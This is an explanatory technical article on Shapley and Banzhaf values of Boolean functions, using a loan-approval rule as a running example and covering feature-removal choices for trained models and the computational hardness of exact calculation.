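# Estimating Shapley values of a black-box Boolean function by sampling feature orderings

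## What is the Shapley value of a Boolean function?

The Shapley value is a rule for dividing the output of a function among its inputs. Each input receives the amount it adds to the output, averaged over all the orders in which the inputs could join. The rule comes from cooperative game theory, the study of what groups of players can achieve together. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a measure of what playing a game is worth, and later researchers derived the same function from apparently quite different assumptions (*Introduction to the Shapley value*, 1988). It has since spread to machine learning, where the "players" may be the input features of a model, the data points in a training set or the members of an ensemble of models (Rozemberczki, Watson and colleagues, *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning*, 2022). Exact calculation soon becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows,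 so researchers often average over a random sample of orders instead.

### Features, coalitions and queries

A Boolean function $f:\{0,1\}^n\to\{0,1\}$ takes n yes/no inputs and returns 0 or 1. The inputs are called features and numbered from 1 to n. A feature is "on" when its value is 1 and "off" when its value is 0. Suppose a lender approves a loan if the applicant has a steady income (feature 1) and also owns a home (feature 2), has a guarantor (feature 3), or both. This rule is the Boolean function $f = x_1 \text{ AND } (x_2 \text{ OR } x_3)$, which is the running example.

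The set of features that are on determines the input. Game theorists call this set a coalition. In *On Shapley Values and Threshold Intervals*, Kalai and Lifshitz (2025) describe a Boolean function as a voting game in which the features are the players and a coalition S wins if f(S) = 1. With n features there are $2^n$ coalitions, from the empty one to the one that contains every feature. The lender's rule has eight coalitions, and three of them win: {1,2}, {1,3} and {1,2,3}.

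Someone who can read the formula for f can reason about it directly. Often nobody can, or the formula is too large to be of use, and the only way to learn about f is to submit an input and read off the output. A function available in this way is an oracle, and each submission is one query. Bachrach, Markakis and colleagues (2009), in *Approximating power indices*, take the query as the basic operation of their algorithms, which frees them from any assumption about how the game is written down. (A trained model seldom arrives as a function of on/off features, and somebody first has to decide what "off" means for it.)

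### The average over orderings

The marginal contribution of feature i to a coalition S that lacks it is $f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)$, the change in output when i is added to S. Since f returns only 0 or 1, the marginal contribution can only be −1, 0 or 1.

The trouble is that it depends on S. Owning a home turns a refusal into an approval for an applicant who has only an income. It does nothing for an applicant who has only a guarantor, and nothing for one who has an income and a guarantor already. Shapley's way out was to let the features arrive in every possible order and take the average. Start with all features off and switch them on one at a time, in an order π. This produces a walk through n + 1 inputs, from all off to all on, and somewhere along it feature i joins the features that came before it. Write $P_i(\pi)$ for that set of predecessors. The Shapley value of feature i is

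$$\varphi_i=\frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\Big[f(P_i(\pi)\cup\{i\})-f(P_i(\pi))\Big],$$

where the sum runs over all n! orderings. For the lender's rule there are six:

| Ordering | Outputs along the walk | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
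| 3, 1, 2 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average** | | **2/3** | **1/6** | **1/6** |

Income gets credit in four orderings out of six, and the home and the guarantor in one each.

### The same average over coalitions

Many orderings repeat the same comparison. In the orderings 2, 3, 1 and 3, 2, 1, for instance, feature 1 joins the same coalition {2,3}, and it makes no difference which of the two arrived first. So fix a feature i and a coalition S of s other features, and count the orderings in which exactly the members of S precede i. The members of S can line up in s! ways, then comes i, and the remaining n − s − 1 features can follow in (n − s − 1)! ways. All of these orderings contribute the same term to the sum. Collecting them gives

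$$\varphi_i=\sum_{S\not\ni i}\frac{s!\,(n-s-1)!}{n!}\Big[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\Big].$$

Some authors, such as Serrano (2007) in *Cooperative Games*, let S include feature i. The weight is then (s − 1)!(n − s)!/n!, which is the same formula with s shifted by 1.

For three features, the weights are 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 for each coalition of one and 1/3 for the coalition of two. Adding income changes the output for {2}, {3} and {2,3}, so its Shapley value is 1/6 + 1/6 + 1/3 = 2/3. Adding home ownership changes the output only for {1}, so its Shapley value is 1/6.

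The weight of a coalition of size s can be written as $\frac{1}{n}\big/\binom{n-1}{s}$. In a random ordering, feature i is equally likely to land in any of the n positions, so the number of its predecessors is equally likely to be anything from 0 to n − 1. Given that number, every coalition of that size is equally likely to be the set of predecessors. Each size therefore gets the same total weight, however many coalitions share it. With 11 features, the empty coalition has a weight of 1/11, the same as the 252 coalitions of size five combined.

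### Why the values add up

Take any one ordering and write $f_0, f_1, \dots, f_n$ for the outputs along its walk. The marginal contributions of the n features are the successive differences, and their sum is

$$(f_1-f_0)+(f_2-f_1)+\dots+(f_n-f_{n-1})=f_n-f_0.$$

Every output in the middle appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and cancels. What remains is f(all on) − f(all off), which is the same number for every ordering, so averaging leaves it unchanged:

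$$\sum_{i=1}^n\varphi_i=f(\text{all on})-f(\text{all off}).$$

The total is therefore 1, 0 or −1. For the lender it is 2/3 + 1/6 + 1/6 = 1.

A feature's Shapley value can be negative. In *From Shapley Value to Model Counting and Back*, Kara, Olteanu and Suciu (2023) compute the values for $x_1 \text{ AND } (x_2 \text{ OR NOT } x_3)$, which could be read as the rule of a lender who requires an income and either a home or no debt. The values of $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ are 5/6, 1/3 and −1/6. In the ordering 1, 3, 2, the output goes 0, 1, 0, 1. The loan is approved when the income is added, refused when the debt is added, and approved again when the home is added. The contributions are therefore 1, −1 and 1, which still add up to 1.

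### Four axioms

Shapley justified averaging over orderings by showing that no other rule satisfies four conditions at once. In his theorem, f may return any real number, and f(all off) = 0.

- Efficiency: the values sum to f(all on).
- Symmetry: two features that add the same amount to every coalition containing neither of them have equal values.
- Null player: a feature that never changes the output has value 0.
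- Additivity: the values for f + g are the values for f plus the values for g.

The running example shows how these four conditions determine the values. In arithmetic, the lender's rule is $x_1x_2+x_1x_3-x_1x_2x_3$. Each product is 1 only when all its features are on, so symmetry, efficiency and the null player condition force its features to share the credit equally, with 1/2 each for the pairs and 1/3 each for the triple. By additivity, feature 1 gets 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/3 = 2/3, and feature 2 gets 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6. Every game is a weighted sum of such products, so the four conditions determine its Shapley values uniquely.

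Serrano considers additivity the condition with the least normative content, a mathematical convenience more than a principle of fairness. He points to a 1985 theorem by H. P. Young that replaces both additivity and the null player condition with the requirement that a player whose marginal contributions are the same in two games should receive the same amount in both. Together with efficiency and symmetry, this requirement again leaves only the Shapley value, so the value can be justified without assuming additivity.

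The sum of two Boolean functions can take the value 2, in which case it is no longer Boolean. Dubey (1975), in *On the uniqueness of the Shapley value*, showed that Shapley's axioms still determine the value uniquely on the class of all games with outputs 0 and 1, but not on the smaller class of monotone games, in which adding a player never turns a win into a loss. Two monotone functions that are not constantly 0 both return 1 when all inputs are 1, so their sum is 2 there and the additivity axiom never applies to them. Using a variant of one axiom, Dubey showed that the Shapley value is also the unique rule for monotone games.

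### The Banzhaf value

The main rival drops the orderings and gives every coalition the same weight:

$$\beta_i=\frac{1}{2^{n-1}}\sum_{S\not\ni i}\Big[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\Big].$$

This is the Banzhaf value. In the lender's rule, income changes the outcome for three of the four coalitions of the other features, while the home and the guarantor each change it for one of four. The Banzhaf values are therefore 3/4, 1/4 and 1/4. They sum to 5/4 rather than 1, so they can't be read as shares. Dividing each by the total gives 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5, but Bachrach and colleagues note that later analysis found that this normalised version lacks certain desirable properties.

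The Shapley and Banzhaf values average the same marginal contributions with different weights, and *Expected Shapley-Like Scores of Boolean Functions* (2024) treats them as two instances of a single score. Guillermo Owen showed that both can be obtained from the expected marginal contribution of feature i when each other feature is switched on independently with probability p. This expectation is the Banzhaf value at p = 1/2, and its average over all p between 0 and 1 is the Shapley value.

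A voter's Shapley and Banzhaf values can differ enormously. Kalai and Lifshitz describe a two-candidate election in which the majority wins unless the margin is below $n^{2/3}$, in which case voter 1, the "judge", decides alone. With n = 1,000, the judge decides whenever the margin is below 100. If all the others vote by tossing fair coins, the margin is typically around 30, so the judge nearly always decides and has a Banzhaf value above 0.99. In a random ordering, the number of voters ahead of the judge is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 999, and the judge's vote matters only when that number is between 450 and 549. The judge's Shapley value is therefore exactly 1/10, and the other 999 voters share the remaining 9/10, about 0.0009 each. The values differ because the Banzhaf value measures influence in electorates that split nearly evenly, while the Shapley value averages influence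 over every level of support.

### Monotone functions and pivots

A Boolean function is monotone if its output never falls from 1 to 0 when a feature switches on. The lender's original rule is monotone, but the version with debt is not. Along any walk, the output of a monotone function changes at most once, from 0 to 1, and the feature that causes the change is called the pivot. Unless f is constant, each walk has exactly one pivot. The pivot's marginal contribution is 1 and every other feature's is 0, so φ_i is the probability that feature i is the pivot in a random ordering. *Conditional Dichotomy of Boolean Ordered Promise CSPs* (2021) uses this probability as the definition of the Shapley value.

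Without monotonicity, φ_i is the probability that feature i turns the output on minus the probability that it turns the output off. Some authors instead count both kinds of change as positive. *Boolean PCSPs through the lens of Fourier Analysis* (2026) defines the Shapley value as an influence, a probability that flipping a feature changes the output, which equals φ_i only for increasing functions. Under that definition, the debt feature's value would be 1/6 instead of −1/6.

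The Shapley value entered political science through the idea of a pivot, the member whose vote completes a majority. In *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System* (1954), Shapley and Martin Shubik wanted to work out each legislator's power from the rules alone. *The Shapley–Shubik and Banzhaf power indices as probabilities* (1988) quotes their explanation: members who all favour a bill vote in random order, and the pivot gets the credit. The order represents degrees of enthusiasm, with the keenest supporters first. Shapley and Shubik did not suppose that anyone actually votes this way.

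Voting weights are a poor guide to power as measured by the Shapley value. De, Diakonikolas and Servedio (2018), in *The Inverse Shapley Value Problem*, describe three voters with 49, 49 and 2 votes, where a proposal needs 51 to pass. Any two voters can pass it, but none can alone. Whoever comes second in an ordering is therefore the pivot, and each voter has a Shapley value of 1/3. Serrano gives the example of a parliament of 100 seats, with two parties of 48 seats and four parties of one seat each. A one-seat party is the pivot only when it comes fourth, behind exactly one large party and two small ones. That happens in 72 of the 720 orderings, so a party with 1% of the seats holds 10% of the power, and each large party holds 30%.

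### Outputs of −1 and +1

Much of the theoretical literature, including the work of De and colleagues, uses −1 and +1 for the two outputs instead of 0 and 1. A switch from the lower output to the higher then counts as 2, which doubles every Shapley value. The lender's values become 4/3, 1/3 and 1/3, which sum to 2. Errors also double, so an error of 0.1 on the −1/+1 scale is an error of 0.05 on the 0/1 scale used here.

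## How does a trained model become a Boolean function?

The lender's rule had yes/no inputs, but a trained model usually takes inputs such as an income in dollars, an age or the pixels of an image, and most models cannot run with an input missing. Chen, Covert and colleagues point out in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) that models are not coalitional games by default. Computing Shapley values therefore requires first building a game around the model, and the values depend on how that game is built.

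### Fixing the model, the case and the outcome

We start with a trained model h, one case x (say, an applicant with n recorded features) and a yes/no outcome, such as "the loan is approved". A coalition S is now the set of features that keep their values from x. The other features are removed, in practice by replacing their values with others. The oracle assembles this composite input, runs h on it, and returns 1 if the outcome is yes and 0 if it is no. This defines a Boolean function f of n bits, and each query requires one run of the model.

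Here, a feature is "on" when the model receives the applicant's true value, whatever that value is. For an applicant without a home, switching the home feature on gives the model the value "no home", which may well change an approval to a refusal. The Shapley values therefore describe the decision about this applicant, not the lender's policy in general. Their sum, f(all on) − f(all off), is the decision on the applicant minus the decision on the replacement values. If both decisions are refusals, the sum is 0.

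Even if the model is monotone, f may not be. Suppose that more income or more savings never hurts an applicant. If an applicant's income is above the replacement value but their savings are below it, switching on income helps them, while switching on savings may hurt them. For such a model, f is guaranteed to be monotone only if the applicant's value for every feature is at least as high as the replacement.

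### Where the replacement values come from

The simplest choice is a fixed baseline, one complete set of feature values such as all zeros or the average of the data. This keeps f Boolean, but the Shapley values depend heavily on which baseline is used. Chen, Covert and colleagues give the example of a linear model that uses height, weight and gender. With zeros as the baseline, a man's gender has a Shapley value of 0 if the data code men as 0, and −10 if they code men as 1, although the two models make identical predictions. An average baseline removes this discrepancy for linear models, but it describes a person who is half male and half female, which never occurs in the data.

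Many methods draw replacement values for the removed features at random from background data, a collection of real cases that often comes from the training set. Marginal removal picks a random background case and copies the removed features from it, ignoring the values of the kept features. Some methods draw each removed feature from a separate case, or uniformly from its range. Conditional removal draws only from cases that match the kept features, so that the combined input remains realistic.

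A toy example in *The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) shows how much these choices can change the Shapley values. A moving company records whether each applicant is male and whether each is a good lifter. Half of the applicants are men who lift well, 40% are men who do not, 10% are women who do not, and none are women who lift well. One model hires all men, and another hires only men who lift well. Both would hire a man who lifts well, and the table below gives his Shapley values. The first two rows follow directly from the definition, and the other four are Merrick and Taly's.

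| Source of replacement values | Hires men: male | Hires men: lifter | Hires men who lift: male | Hires men who lift: lifter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline: woman, poor lifter | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Fixed baseline: man, poor lifter | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Random applicant (marginal) | 0.10 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Separate random applicant for each feature | 0.10 | 0 | 0.075 | 0.475 |
| Uniform | 0.50 | 0 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
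| Conditional on kept features | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.028 | 0.472 |

In the last row, conditional removal gives lifting half of the credit, even though the model that hires all men ignores lifting. With both features removed, the chance of a yes is 0.9, the share of men. Knowing that the applicant lifts well raises the chance to 1, because only men lift well. Lifting contributes 0.1 when it comes first and 0 when it comes second, which averages to 0.05.

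The background data matter as much as the rule for drawing from them. Some software replaces a large background with a few cluster centres to reduce the number of queries. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) stresses that this changes the Shapley values being estimated, since each background distribution has its own. Sampling more orderings brings the estimate closer to the value for the background in use, but doesn't reduce the difference between the values for two backgrounds.

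### From retraining to SHAP

Statisticians were averaging over orderings long before machine learning researchers did. In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) trace the practice to work by Kruskal in 1987 and by Lipovetsky and Conklin in 2001 on the importance of predictors in linear regression.

For individual predictions, this line of work starts with Erik Štrumbelj and Igor Kononenko's method, IME. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) describes two versions of it. The 2009 version removed features by training a separate model for every subset of them, which for 20 features would mean about a million models. The 2010 version kept a single model, replaced removed features with uniform random values, and estimated the Shapley values by sampling. In 2016, Datta, Sen and Zick's Quantitative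 Input Influence drew each removed feature's value from that feature's own distribution in the data.

Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee popularized the approach in 2017 with SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). They defined the game by conditional removal, but conditional distributions are hard to estimate, so their general-purpose algorithm, KernelSHAP, used marginal removal as an approximation. The approximation is exact if the features are independent. Researchers soon disagreed about whether the conditional definition or the marginal implementation was the mistake.

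### The dispute over removal

Covert and colleagues make the case for conditional removal from probability theory. A classifier usually estimates the probability of an outcome Y given all the features. If only the features in S are known, the law of total probability fixes what the estimate should be:

$$P(Y=1\mid x_S)=\sum_{r}h(x_S,r)\,P(r\mid x_S),$$

where h is the estimated probability and r runs over the possible values of the removed features. They prove that no other way of extending the model to partial inputs is consistent with both the model and the distribution of the data. In the hiring example, marginal removal puts the chance that a good lifter is hired by the first model at 0.9, although every good lifter in the data is a man and would be hired.

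Marginal removal also feeds the model impossible inputs. The lecture *Shapley values* (Covert and Lee, 2022) gives the example of a male housewife. Kumar and colleagues describe a model whose third feature is always the product of the first two. Replacing only one of the three almost always produces an input unlike anything in the training data, so the explanation depends on how the model extrapolates.

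On the other side, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that SHAP is wrong to define feature removal by the conditional average, and that the marginal average it uses as an approximation is the right definition. They say that to learn how an input affects a program, one should change that input and leave the others alone. The relevant causes are the numbers entered into the program, which can be set independently even when the facts they represent are closely linked. Intervening in this way gives exactly the marginal average. In their example, a model returns $x_1$, $x_2$ is always equal to $x_1$, and the values 0 and 1 are equally common. When both features equal 1, conditional removal gives each a Shapley value of 1/4, although the model never uses $x_2$. Marginal removal gives 1/2 to $x_1$ and 0 to $x_2$.

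This does not violate the null player axiom, because the axiom applies to the game, and in the conditional game $x_2$ changes the payoff by carrying information about $x_1$. Whether crediting a feature the model doesn't use is a flaw depends on what one wants to know. An auditor who suspects that a lender is using postcode as a stand-in for race may be glad that race receives credit even though it is not an input to the model.

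Kumar and colleagues call the choice a catch-22. Besides the problem of impossible inputs, they show that adding a redundant feature changes conditional values. To illustrate, suppose a model outputs 1 only when A and B are both 1, where A and B are independent fair coin tosses. When both are 1, each has a value of 3/8. If we add C, a copy of B, as a third player, the value of A rises to 5/12, while B and C get 1/6 each, or 1/3 together. The model's decisions are the same as before, and A's value rose only because B's credit was split with C.

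Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, reply that each method is right for its own purpose. They trained a model of loan defaults and, for each applicant, reset up to ten features to their averages, starting with those that had the highest Shapley values. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking. They also simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and the conditional ranking recovered more of the 40. The loan result is nearly guaranteed, because in a linear model a feature's marginal value is exactly the change in output from resetting it to its average. The gene result is more informative, but it depends on the model. Chen and colleagues had used a type of regression that tends to pick one gene from a correlated group, and they found that a variant that spreads its weights over the group also spreads the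 credit, without conditional removal.

*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes a third approach. It uses knowledge of which features cause which others, so that a feature also gets credit for its effects through other features. This avoids treating correlation as influence, but someone has to supply the causal knowledge.

The choice between marginal and conditional removal is still open in 2026, and researchers disagree about which is standard. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional version as standard. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) reports that recent releases of TreeSHAP, the widely used version for decision trees, default to marginal removal, and that the choice is not settled. *RelShap* (2026) is a compromise that can keep marginal draws but rules out combinations that break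 known relations between features. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) ask authors to report which assumptions they used, since the marginal and conditional games agree only if the features are independent.

The choice of removal method may matter less to users than to theorists. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) showed explanations based on eight removal methods to 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts, over 3,735 case reviews. None of the eight reliably made decisions more accurate than showing no explanation. Several made people more confident, and conditional removal raised the odds of a higher confidence rating by 58%. The study covers financial and medical risk models with tabular data. It offers little evidence about which values are correct, but it suggests that users' confidence is a poor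 guide to their correctness.

The case for marginal removal is stronger when the goal is to find out what a given model does with its features, because it assigns a Shapley value of zero to features the model ignores. However, some of the behaviour it measures occurs only on unrealistic inputs.

### When removal is random

With random replacement, the payoff of a coalition is the average decision over all possible replacements, which can be any number between 0 and 1, so the game is no longer Boolean. Estimating that average at every step of a walk would take many queries.

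There is no need to do so. For a background case r, let $f_r(S)$ be the decision when the features outside S come from r. Each $f_r$ is an ordinary Boolean function with r as its fixed baseline, and the marginal game is the average $F(S)=\mathbb{E}_r[f_r(S)]$. Shapley values are linear, so

$$\varphi_i(F)=\mathbb{E}_r\big[\varphi_i(f_r)\big]=\mathbb{E}_{r,\pi}\Big[f_r(P_i(\pi)\cup\{i\})-f_r(P_i(\pi))\Big].$$

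Merrick and Taly use this decomposition to compute confidence intervals, and *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) proves it for a finite background. It holds in the hiring table for the model that hires men who lift. The values for (male, lifter) are (0.5, 0.5) when the baseline is a woman who lifts poorly, (0, 1) when it is a man who lifts poorly, and (0, 0) when it is a man who lifts well. Their average, weighted by 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5, is (0.05, 0.45), which matches the marginal values.

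Each walk uses one randomly drawn ordering and one randomly drawn background case, which stays fixed for all n + 1 queries. Each marginal contribution is still −1, 0 or 1, and a feature's average contribution over many walks tends to its Shapley value. The contributions within a walk still add up to the last output minus the first. That total can now vary between walks because the starting input varies, but error bounds that rely only on independent walks and a limited range of contributions still apply.

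Using one background case per walk also gives the lowest variance for a fixed number of queries. Let a be the variance of feature i's contribution across orderings after averaging over background cases, and c the average variance across background cases for a given ordering. With m walks and one case each, the variance of the estimate is (a + c)/m. Averaging over B cases in each walk allows only m/B walks for the same number of queries, and the variance becomes (a + c/B)/(m/B) = (Ba + c)/m, which is never smaller.

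The model's output may be random too, as when a language model samples its words. If the random seed can be fixed for the length of a walk, nothing changes. Otherwise, the estimator can query each coalition in the walk once and use that output to compute the contributions of both the feature just added and the next one. The contributions still lie in {−1, 0, 1}, still telescope, and are still correct on average. But a feature that the model ignores can now have a contribution of 1 or −1 by chance, and even a monotone function can appear to switch back and forth. For example, if every output is an independent fair coin toss, a walk through 20 features has 10 output changes on average, although every Shapley value is 0.

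Conditional removal has the same difficulty. The distribution of replacements changes each time another feature is kept, so one background case cannot be used for the whole walk. Drawing new replacements for each coalition keeps the estimate unbiased, as long as the draws come from the conditional distribution.

### A decision or a probability

Most models return a score or a probability, and a threshold turns it into a decision. Suppose that an applicant's probability of repaying is 0.30 with everything removed, and that income adds 0.25, a home 0.10 and a guarantor 0.05, whatever else is on. These additions are the Shapley values of the probability. The values of the decision depend on where the lender draws the line:

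| Approval threshold | Coalitions that win approval | Income | Home | Guarantor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | any with income | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.58 | income with a home, a guarantor or both | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| 0.68 | all three together | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The middle row is the lender's rule from the running example. With a threshold of 0.25, every coalition wins and all three Shapley values are 0, even though the features raise the probability from 0.30 to 0.70. Shapley values for a decision show which features moved the probability across the threshold, but do not reflect changes that stay on one side of it.

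With random removal, it also matters whether we threshold before or after averaging. Suppose two background cases lead to probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, and the threshold is 0.5. Thresholding first gives decisions of 1 and 0, which average to 0.5, while averaging first gives a probability of 0.55 and so a decision of 1. Thresholding the average gives a true Boolean function, but each value takes many queries to find, and using one background case per walk no longer gives an unbiased estimate.

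### One case or a whole dataset

With marginal removal, each feature's Shapley values average to exactly 0 over cases drawn from the same population as the background, so this average can't describe the model as a whole. If a case x and a background case r swap roles and the ordering is reversed, the walk from r to x passes through the same inputs backwards, and every contribution changes sign. Both walks are equally likely, so their contributions cancel in the average. For the model that hires all men, in a population that is 90% men, being male contributes 0.1 for each man and being female contributes −0.9 for each woman, so the average is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

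A common remedy is to average the absolute values, which gives 0.18 in this example. The result ranks features by the size of their effect, but it no longer divides up a total. It also requires a good estimate for each case, because errors of opposite sign no longer cancel.

The payoff can also measure the model's performance instead of its answer. Covert and colleagues list several such methods, including SAGE, which measures how much each feature reduces the model's average prediction error. In a Boolean version, the payoff is 1 if the decision matches the true label and 0 if it does not. Averaged over labelled cases, the Shapley values divide among the features the accuracy gained by giving the model each case's own features instead of an unrelated case's. Each walk then needs a random labelled case as well as a random background case and ordering, and its contributions are again −1, 0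 or 1. Rozemberczki and colleagues note, for feature selection, that linearity allows values from separate datasets to be combined without starting again. Here, the combined value is an average weighted by the number of cases in each dataset.

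## Why estimate the values, and why with additive error?

The case, the outcome and the replacement values determine f, and therefore its Shapley values. Computing these values exactly is usually infeasible, even when the formula for f is known.

### Every coalition counts

The coalition formula for φ_i uses each of the $2^n$ outputs exactly once, each with nonzero weight. Suppose an algorithm has queried every coalition except one, T. Both f(T) = 0 and f(T) = 1 fit the answers, but they lead to different Shapley values for every feature. The algorithm therefore needs all $2^n$ queries to guarantee the exact value for even one feature.

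Allowing occasional mistakes hardly reduces the number of queries needed. Suppose that f is 0 everywhere with probability 1/2, and otherwise is 1 on a single coalition chosen uniformly at random and 0 on the rest. In the second case, an algorithm making q queries finds that coalition with probability at most $q/2^n$. If every query returns 0, the algorithm's best guess is that f is constant. It is therefore right with probability at most $1/2+q/2^{n+1}$, so being right 95% of the time requires querying at least 90% of the $2^n$ coalitions.

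If f is known to be monotone, an algorithm can skip some of the queries. Suppose there are 20 features and f is 1 when more than half are on. Changing the output on any one coalition of size 10 or 11 leaves the function monotone, so the algorithm has to query all 352,716 coalitions of those sizes, but it can infer the outputs on the other two thirds.

Computing exact Shapley values for a general model takes on the order of $2^n$ evaluations, according to Musco and Witter (2024) in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*. At a millisecond per query, that is 17 minutes for 20 features, 12 days for 30 and more than 35,000 years for 50. With a handful of features, enumeration is the better choice, provided it runs over coalitions and not orderings. Thirteen players have 8,192 coalitions but 6.2 billion orderings. Working from the definition, Bachrach and colleagues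 needed about an hour on a standard PC to compute the exact Shapley values of a 13-player game.

### When the formula is known

The owner of a model can read its formula as well as query it. This makes exact Shapley values quick to compute for some kinds of model, but not for many others, where computing them amounts to a hard counting problem.

The class #P consists of problems that involve counting solutions, where any proposed solution can be checked in polynomial time. This means that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. Examples include counting the inputs that make a formula true, or the ways to colour a map with three colours so that no neighbouring regions share a colour. A problem is #P-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in #P. Researchers widely believe that no such algorithm exists (Arenas, Barceló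 and colleagues, 2021, *On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations*).

Kara and colleagues prove that computing Shapley values is as hard as counting the inputs on which f is 1, up to polynomial factors. The result holds for any class of functions that stays closed when an OR of new features replaces an old one. To get from counting to Shapley values, write $\#_k f$ for the number of winning coalitions of size k. The weights depend only on size, so

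$$\varphi_i=\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}\frac{k!\,(n-k-1)!}{n!}\Big[\#_k f_{i=1}-\#_k f_{i=0}\Big],$$

where $f_{i=1}$ and $f_{i=0}$ are f with feature i fixed on or off. Thus 2n counts replace $2^n$ outputs.

A counting program returns only the total number of winning coalitions across all sizes. We can separate the sizes by replacing each feature with an OR of ℓ copies and varying ℓ. The OR is on in $2^\ell-1$ ways and off in one, so each winning coalition of size k becomes $(2^\ell-1)^k$ winning coalitions. The lender's rule has two winning coalitions of size 2 and one of size 3, so its total is 3 with one copy of each feature, $2\cdot 3^2+3^3=45$ with two copies and $2\cdot 7^2+7^3=441$ with three. Using n + 1 different values of ℓ gives n + 1 linear equations, which determine the number of winning coalitions of each size from 0 to n.

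Copies also work in the other direction, letting us count winning coalitions from Shapley values. We leave feature i alone and give every other feature ℓ copies. A group of copies is on as soon as its first member arrives, so feature i tends to join larger coalitions as ℓ grows. Its Shapley values for n different choices of ℓ weight the coalition sizes differently enough that we can recover the difference in brackets for each size. Combining these differences over all the features gives the number of winning coalitions.

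Computing Shapley values exactly can be hard even for simple formulas. Suppose a lender approves anyone who has at least one pair of features from a list, where each pair takes one feature from group A and one from group B. Checking an applicant against the list is quick, but counting the winning coalitions is #P-hard, so computing the Shapley values is #P-hard too.

Shapley values are no easier to compute for weighted scores in general. Bachrach and colleagues cite a proof that the problem is #P-complete when a coalition wins by reaching a quota of weighted votes, and a credit scorecard is a rule of this kind. But the difficulty comes from weights with many digits. If the points are small whole numbers, one can build a table that counts coalitions by size and total score, adding one feature at a time. For 20 features worth 100 points altogether, the table has about 2,000 entries.

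### Decision trees and tractable circuits

A decision tree tests one feature at a time until it reaches a leaf, which gives the output. Every input reaches exactly one leaf, so the tree's function f is a sum of simple functions, one for each leaf labeled 1. Each feature's Shapley value for f is therefore the sum of its Shapley values for those functions.

Suppose that reaching a certain leaf requires p features to be on and q to be off. A feature that must be on contributes 1 if it arrives after the other p − 1 and before all q. A feature that must be off contributes −1 if it arrives after all p and before the other q − 1. Their Shapley values are therefore

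$$\frac{(p-1)!\,q!}{(p+q)!}\qquad\text{and}\qquad-\frac{p!\,(q-1)!}{(p+q)!}.$$

A tree for the lender's rule, which requires an income and either a home or no debt, has two leaves that approve. The first requires an income and a home, and gives each a value of 1/2. The second requires an income, no home and no debt, and gives income 1/3 and home and debt −1/6 each. Adding the values from the two leaves gives 5/6 for income, 1/3 for home and −1/6 for debt, the same values as before, without listing any orderings.

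The same idea extends to deterministic decomposable circuits, which are built from AND, OR and NOT gates under two restrictions. The inputs to an OR gate can never be true together, so their counts add. The inputs to an AND gate share no features, so their counts multiply. The lender's original rule, $x_1$ AND ($x_2$ OR $x_3$), breaks the first restriction because an applicant may have both a home and a guarantor. Replacing the OR with "$x_2$, or else $x_3$ without $x_2$" fixes this. Kara and colleagues show that Shapley values on such circuits take polynomial time to compute, and Arenas and colleagues prove the same for SHAP values when the features are independent. Arenas and colleagues also show that dropping either restriction makes computing SHAP values #P-hard.

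Converting an arbitrary formula into such a circuit can take exponential time, so the method mostly shifts the difficulty to the conversion step. It is useful when the conversion is fast or when the same circuit can be reused for many applicants.

### Thresholds and replacement values

Computing SHAP values can be much easier for a model's score than for the decision based on it. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues, 2020) proves that with independent features, computing SHAP values is as hard as computing the model's average output. SHAP values are therefore easy to compute for linear regression, decision trees and random forests that average their trees' outputs, but #P-hard to compute for logistic regression and neural networks with sigmoid units.

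*On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) extends the easy cases to dependent features generated by a hidden Markov model, in which a chain of unobserved states produces the data. It gives polynomial-time algorithms for fixed baselines and for marginal removal, covering decision trees, linear regression and tree ensembles used for regression. *Tractability Frontiers of the Shapley Value for Aggregate Conjunctive Queries* (2025) similarly separates easy cases from hard ones for database queries.

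The restriction to regression matters because f is a yes/no decision. Suppose each tree in an ensemble uses one feature and assigns points for it. Each feature's Shapley value for the total score is then the points it adds. If the lender approves totals above a threshold, the ensemble becomes a weighted vote, and computing the Shapley values of the decision is #P-hard in general.

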